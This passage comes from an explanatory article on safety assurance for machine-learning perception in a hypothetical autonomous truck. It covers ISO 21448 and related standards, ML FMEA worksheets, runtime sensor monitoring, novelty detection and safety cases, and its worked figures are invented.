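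The 72 percent figure assumes the experts find 40 of the 50 serious conditions. Evidence that they can do this is weak, since the two groups at the warfarin clinic differed even on the serious risks. A team no better at finding serious conditions than minor ones would remove only 30 percent of the harm.

Even the better result leaves ten serious conditions, which together occur once in a million kilometres. If every occurrence killed someone, just one of the ten conditions would give the truck a death rate about 15 times the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used as a benchmark.

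## Combining expert analysis with testing and monitoring

Even a good expert team misses some serious conditions. ISO 21448 therefore places expert analysis early in a longer process. Developers also have to test the vehicle, look for unexpected conditions in traffic, decide whether to release the vehicle, and monitor it after release.

### The process of ISO 21448

A company first describes what its truck should do and where it will drive, and works out which behaviour could hurt someone. It also has to put numbers on its goals. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains that the standard requires an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, and validation targets that developers can use to argue that they have met the criterion. For the truck, the criterion might be at most one collision with a pedestrian in a million kilometres. By the rule of three,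 the target would be 3 million kilometres without a collision.

The next table shows how the process applies to the movers' mirror and to a second, invented condition. Area 2 contains the known hazardous scenarios, and Area 3 contains the unknown ones.

| Activity | What happens at the truck company | Effect on the areas |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The team thinks of the movers' mirror | Shrinks Area 3 by moving the mirror to Area 2 |
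| Modify the design | The truck now brakes for a radar echo without a matching box | Shrinks Area 2 if the change works |
| Test known scenarios | Engineers stage crossings with a mirror in the yard | Measures the risk in Area 2, and leads to further changes if the truck fails |
| Explore unknown scenarios | On a varied test route, the truck fails to brake for a man in a cloud of steam | Shrinks Area 3 by moving the steam to Area 2 |
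| Decide on release | Managers compare the remaining risk with the acceptance criteria | Shrinks neither area |
| Monitor in use | Trucks report near misses that nobody foresaw | Shrinks Area 3 after release, and Area 2 once engineers fix the causes |

A good brainstorming session temporarily enlarges Area 2, so a company that judged its safety by the number of known hazards would appear to be getting less safe.

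The later tests also depend on the expert analysis. Burton notes that testing a finished system can reveal unknown triggering conditions, but that engineers need to understand what causes the errors before they can confidently estimate a failure rate from such tests. Expert analysis is one way to get that understanding.

### What the standards require of the training process

Several documents call for an analysis of how developers build a learned model, but they differ in how binding and specific they are. The table's third column lists claims from *Introducing the ML FMEA*.

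| Document | What it contains | What the ML FMEA's authors claim |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | An annex describes the need to analyse the offline training process | The template documents insufficiencies that arise in the pipeline |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Developers must analyse their datasets for safety | The method can "aid in compliance" |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in safety functions generally | An FMEA of the process appears in a list of methods | The method can help demonstrate agreement |
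| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Training and test data must be acceptable, and the model acceptably robust to variation in the data | The worksheet can be evidence in a safety case |

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. *Introducing the ML FMEA* first describes the report as listing a process FMEA and later as recommending one, which is a stronger claim.

ISO/PAS 8800 has the most detailed requirements. Hawkins (2025) lists many of them in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Developers must identify possible shortcomings in a dataset, find their root causes, and determine whether they could violate a safety requirement. They must also specify countermeasures and link every requirement on the data to a safety requirement. These tasks correspond closely to an FMEA's columns for failure modes, causes, effects and controls,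 which supports the case for the ML FMEA.

A company doesn't have to use an FMEA. It could instead choose STPA, the method that examines control commands, which has a worked example in the annexes to the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO/PAS 8800 also has requirements that no worksheet can meet. For example, every test case needs a pass/fail criterion, and developers have to plan safety measures for the model while it is in use.

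UL 4600 leaves even more to the developer. According to Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, it requires evidence that a system is safe but doesn't prescribe any technology for achieving this, and it was written for highly autonomous vehicles. The predecessor of ISO 21448 had a narrower scope. According to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), it covered only automation levels 1 and 2, where a person still drives with assistance.

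*Introducing the ML FMEA* claims that the method can address "many if not all" of the activities in the most widely followed standards. It may address many of those concerned with training, but it can't address all the activities, because some, such as road testing, can't be done with a worksheet. The later comparison by Schmitt and colleagues, which covers these four documents and ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving, can show an assessor where a worksheet might count as evidence, but the assessor still has to judge whether the team filled it in well.

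*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this has not been done for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. For the truck, someone has to work out how many pedestrians the detector may miss if the truck is to hit at most one person in a million kilometres, because neither an FMEA nor ISO/PAS 8800 supplies that figure.

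The documents are also changing, so a company should check which editions are current before comparing its worksheets with them. At Torc's June 2025 session, Seifert mentioned an emerging standard, ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety.

### Half-hidden pedestrians from the worksheet to the road

The worked row about half-hidden pedestrians shows how one finding can pass through the whole process. All the numbers for the truck are invented.

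The team recommends a box around any visible part of a person, but annotators could draw it around just the head and shoulders they can see, or around the whole body, including the legs behind the car. If the truck estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box, where the feet should touch the road, a box that ends at the bonnet will make the woman seem farther away than she is. Hawkins deals with a similar problem for partly hidden road signs by requiring the box to contain the entire sign, whatever is in front of it. He also has the company train its annotators on hidden signs and check a random sample of their boxes. The truck company adopts the same box rule for people.

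Next, the developers need a requirement that they can test. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. Developers also have to state the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. The limit on consecutive misses is easy to overlook. In Hawkins's example, the model has to detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the pictures in which one is within 80 metres. A pedestrian detector could meet a similar target by missing every person briefly, which is probably harmless, or by never detecting one person in twenty. People half hidden by a car are likely to be among those it never detects, because the car is in front of them in every picture. The truck's detector is therefore required to find anyone within 40 metres who is at least a quarter visible, and must not miss the same person in more than three consecutive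 pictures.

A separate team then builds the test set, since the original annotators might repeat their mistakes. Hawkins likewise has people outside the development team create the final test data, and has experts suggest difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Covering every combination soon becomes impractical. His example has six conditions with three or four levels each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If all of them were possible for each of his 43 types of sign, one picture of each would require 74,304 pictures, but the whole collection has about 52,000. Choosing which combinations matter again requires expert judgement.

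The truck's test set has 600 half-hidden people. The old detector missed 180 of them, and the retrained one misses 12. To catch some of those 12, the engineers have the truck check the camera against lidar while driving. If lidar reports an object next to the truck's path and the detector has drawn no box there, the truck slows down. Lidar reports an object for 9 of the 12. For the other three, it merges the person with the parked car. The two sensors view the scene from nearly the same place, so whatever hides a person from one tends to hide the person from the other.

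### An indicator with a threshold

Once the trucks are in service, the company needs to know whether the fix still works. *Introducing the ML FMEA* recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements with an expected range, so engineers can notice a problem before it becomes a hazard. The truck company counts how often lidar reports an object without a box and the object turns out to be a person. Based on its tests, it expects about 4 such events in 10,000 km, a distance its ten trucks cover in five days.

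A lower alarm threshold would reveal a change sooner but waste more of the engineers' time on false alarms. If the events occur independently at the expected rate, about 0.8 percent of the five-day periods will have 10 or more, so an alarm set at 10 will go off falsely about once in 20 months. If the true rate triples, about three periods in four will set off the alarm. If it only doubles, about one in four will, so the company will typically need two or three weeks to notice.

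In November, the company starts deliveries in a district with cars parked along both sides of every street, and the count reaches 13. This does not prove that the detector has become worse. If the trucks pass three times as many parked cars per kilometre in the new district, the same detector should produce about three times as many events. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that a count does not give a rate unless someone also records the exposure. Counting events per thousand parked cars would have allowed for the change.

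The engineers look at the 13 recordings anyway, and in 8 of them the person is standing behind a car and visible through its windows. The labelling instructions tell annotators to skip people inside vehicles, and the annotators took these people for passengers. Nobody had foreseen this mistake, so the team adds a row to the worksheet under the step for constructing ground truth, changes the instructions, and has the pictures relabelled. ISO/PAS 8800 requires this kind of loop. According to Hawkins, developers have to set up their dataset work so that they can respond to shortcomings they observe in use.

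The retrained detector is a new model, so the company has to repeat the test with the 600 half-hidden people, this time adding people behind windows, and work out a new expected count for the indicator.

The indicator counts a person only if lidar or the camera eventually detects them, so it leaves out anyone both sensors miss throughout. The company needs another source for those cases, such as reports from drivers or people on the pavement.

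### Monitors and the "unknown failure"

The lidar check is a simple case of runtime monitoring, in which software checks for signs of failure while the vehicle is driving. Antonante and colleagues describe a more general method. Engineers list the parts of the perception system and their outputs, and assign each a set of failure modes, such as "mis-detection" for an output that is missing an object. They also define tests that compare the outputs with each other. When some tests fail, one version of the method searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results.

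Suppose the truck's camera reports a clear road while lidar and radar both report an obstacle. A single fault in the camera would explain the disagreement, so the monitor identifies the camera as faulty. This is usually sensible, but on a steep loading ramp, lidar and radar might both mistake the slope for an obstacle, and the camera would be right. With only two sensors, the monitor could detect that something was wrong but not which sensor was at fault.

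Antonante and colleagues used a simulator to test their monitors on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The monitors typically needed less than five milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios they gave enough warning to stop the vehicle before an accident. But the researchers chose which failures to recreate, so the experiment is weaker evidence about failures nobody has listed.

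Engineers can extend such a monitor by adding a generic "unknown failure" to each part's list. Suppose the camera's list contains only glare and a dirty lens. If the camera disagrees with the other sensors for another reason, the monitor might wrongly diagnose a dirty lens, spray it with water and let the truck drive on. With the generic entry, it can report that the camera has failed for an unknown reason. The truck can then slow down and save the recording for the engineers.

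This is useful because a safe response often doesn't depend on the cause. But the entry makes the list complete only nominally, much like the category "all other problems" in the fault-tree experiment. It doesn't help anyone foresee a failure, and it has an effect only when at least one test fails. If the camera and lidar outputs both represent the reflection in the movers' mirror as a real street, and radar detects nothing, all the outputs agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

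### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Novelty detection works with a single sensor and is meant to flag objects unlike anything in the training data. The National Academies recommend a novelty detector for each learned component.

A learned model turns each object into a list of numbers, and the novelty detector measures how far that list is from the lists for familiar objects. Real lists are long and their numbers have no names, but suppose a simplified model uses only two, one for how upright and narrow an object is and one for how much it resembles a box on wheels. Pedestrians in the training pictures lie close to (0.9, 0.1) and cars close to (0.1, 0.9). The engineers set the alarm to go off for any object more than 0.3 away from both points.

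| Object | Its numbers | Distance to the nearest familiar group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.57 | Alarm |
| A life-size advertising figure | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | No alarm, taken for a pedestrian |
| A worker hidden behind a tall cage on wheels | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.14 | No alarm, taken for a car |

The advertising figure is flat, but the model has no number for flatness because it could be trained to tell pedestrians from cars without one. The National Academies call deep learning systems "lazy" because they learn only the features that their training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the novelty detector can't detect the difference. The man on the steel ramp may be an extreme case. If the model depends on shadows, it could give a man without one nearly the same numbers as an empty ramp, which is completely familiar.

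Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch the worker with the cage, but it would also set off alarms for ordinary cars with slightly unusual shapes. If a truck passes 5,000 objects a day and 1 percent of them cause a false alarm, it will slow down unnecessarily 50 times a day.

It is also hard to measure how well a novelty detector works. Developers can keep all pictures of, say, prams out of training and check whether the detector flags them. This is a fair test only if future surprises resemble the withheld pictures, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check that assumption before deployment. Once a company has collected such pictures, it will also usually want to train on them, which makes them unusable for this test.

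Expert analysis can reduce this problem but can't remove it. The National Academies suggest that designers specify how objects are likely to vary, such as in height, colour and speed, and collect data that vary in those ways. If a test driver mentions that workers push cages, ladders and rolled-up carpets, the developers can collect more varied data. A model needs more features to tell these objects apart, and those features make a later surprise more likely to look unfamiliar to the novelty detector. The detector therefore depends partly on the experts whose omissions it is supposed to catch.

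### What the worksheet supports in a safety case

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and backs each one with evidence. At Torc's session, Pennar explained that a claim about a learned model needs both test results, from simulation, closed courses and public roads, and an account of the process that produced the model. He would include the ML FMEA in that account.

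The distinction is a good one, and it helps to apply it to specific claims. For the half-hidden pedestrians, they might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is the worksheet enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The team considered how annotators treat half-hidden people and chose a remedy | The dated worksheet row | Yes |
| The annotators follow the new rule | A check of randomly chosen labels | No |
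| The detector misses at most 4 percent of half-hidden people | The independent test set | No |
| The truck hits at most one pedestrian in a million kilometres | Driving data, or a calculation from tested parts | No |
| No serious failure is missing from the list | None that could settle it | No |

*Introducing the ML FMEA* goes further and suggests that the worksheet can support a claim that developers built the pipeline "with the highest level of rigor". A completed worksheet records which questions a team asked and what it decided, but a team could also produce one in an afternoon by copying the template. An assessor would therefore also want to know who took part, how long they spent, and whether anyone carried out the actions.

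The scores can't support a claim about failure rates either. The team lowered the risk priority number for half-hidden pedestrians from 280 to 60, but this doesn't mean the truck became 4.7 times safer, because the number is a product of ranks. In an answer at Torc's session, the speaker used a target of ten failures in a billion hours, which ISO 26262 applies to random hardware faults. By the rule of three, a company would need 300 million hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate directly.

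The worksheet does make the other evidence easier to judge. Without it, an assessor who reads that the detector missed 12 of 600 people can't tell why the company tested those 600. The row explains the choice and helps the assessor decide what to ask next, such as whether the test set includes people behind hedges. The date on the later row about people behind car windows shows that the team added it only after an alarm, so the assessor knows that the original analysis missed this case and the monitoring caught it.
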